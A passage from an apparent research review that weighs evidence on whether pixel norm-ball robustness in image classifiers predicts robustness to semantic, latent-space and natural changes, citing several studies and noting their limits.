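Mangal and colleagues claim that norm-ball robustness is the foundation of other kinds, which is largely right for proofs. For trained classifiers, the experiments support a weaker claim, that pixel robustness helps with small shears, mild corruptions and some unseen ones, but helps less as the change grows. It is also not required for other kinds of robustness. The face classifier with the longest latent distance was among the least robust to pixel attacks, and Wu and colleagues certified most images against learned brightness changes on an ordinary MNIST classifier not trained against pixel attacks.

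Increasing pixel robustness can also introduce errors. Tramèr and colleagues found that classifiers trained at large pixel radii miss changes that alter a digit's true label. None of these transfer tests would detect this error, because they all use changes that are assumed to preserve the label.

Carlini and colleagues expect a classifier that fails on the pixel ball to fail under realistic changes too. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers fit this prediction, since pixel noise easily fools them and they classified only 10% of the images correctly under the strongest latent attack. But the pixel-robust classifiers were still correct on only 21% to 24%. If nearly every classifier fails a demanding semantic test, failure is easy to predict, and the prediction is little help in choosing a classifier. For the face classifiers, where such a choice had to be made, accuracy on clean photographs was the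 better guide.

A failed pixel test is an even weaker predictor of failure when no attacker chooses the change. On RIVAL-10, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept its label under almost every random move in latent space. Zhang and colleagues did not attack its pixels, but classifiers without special training generally fail such attacks. A failed pixel test is therefore a reason to expect trouble from an attacker who can edit the image file, but it does not replace a test on photographs taken in fog or low sun.

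These conclusions come from small and medium-sized image classifiers and from generators that are autoencoders or GANs. None of the four studies tests the large vision models now in use or attacks a pixel-robust classifier with images from a diffusion model, which could produce more varied and more realistic changes.
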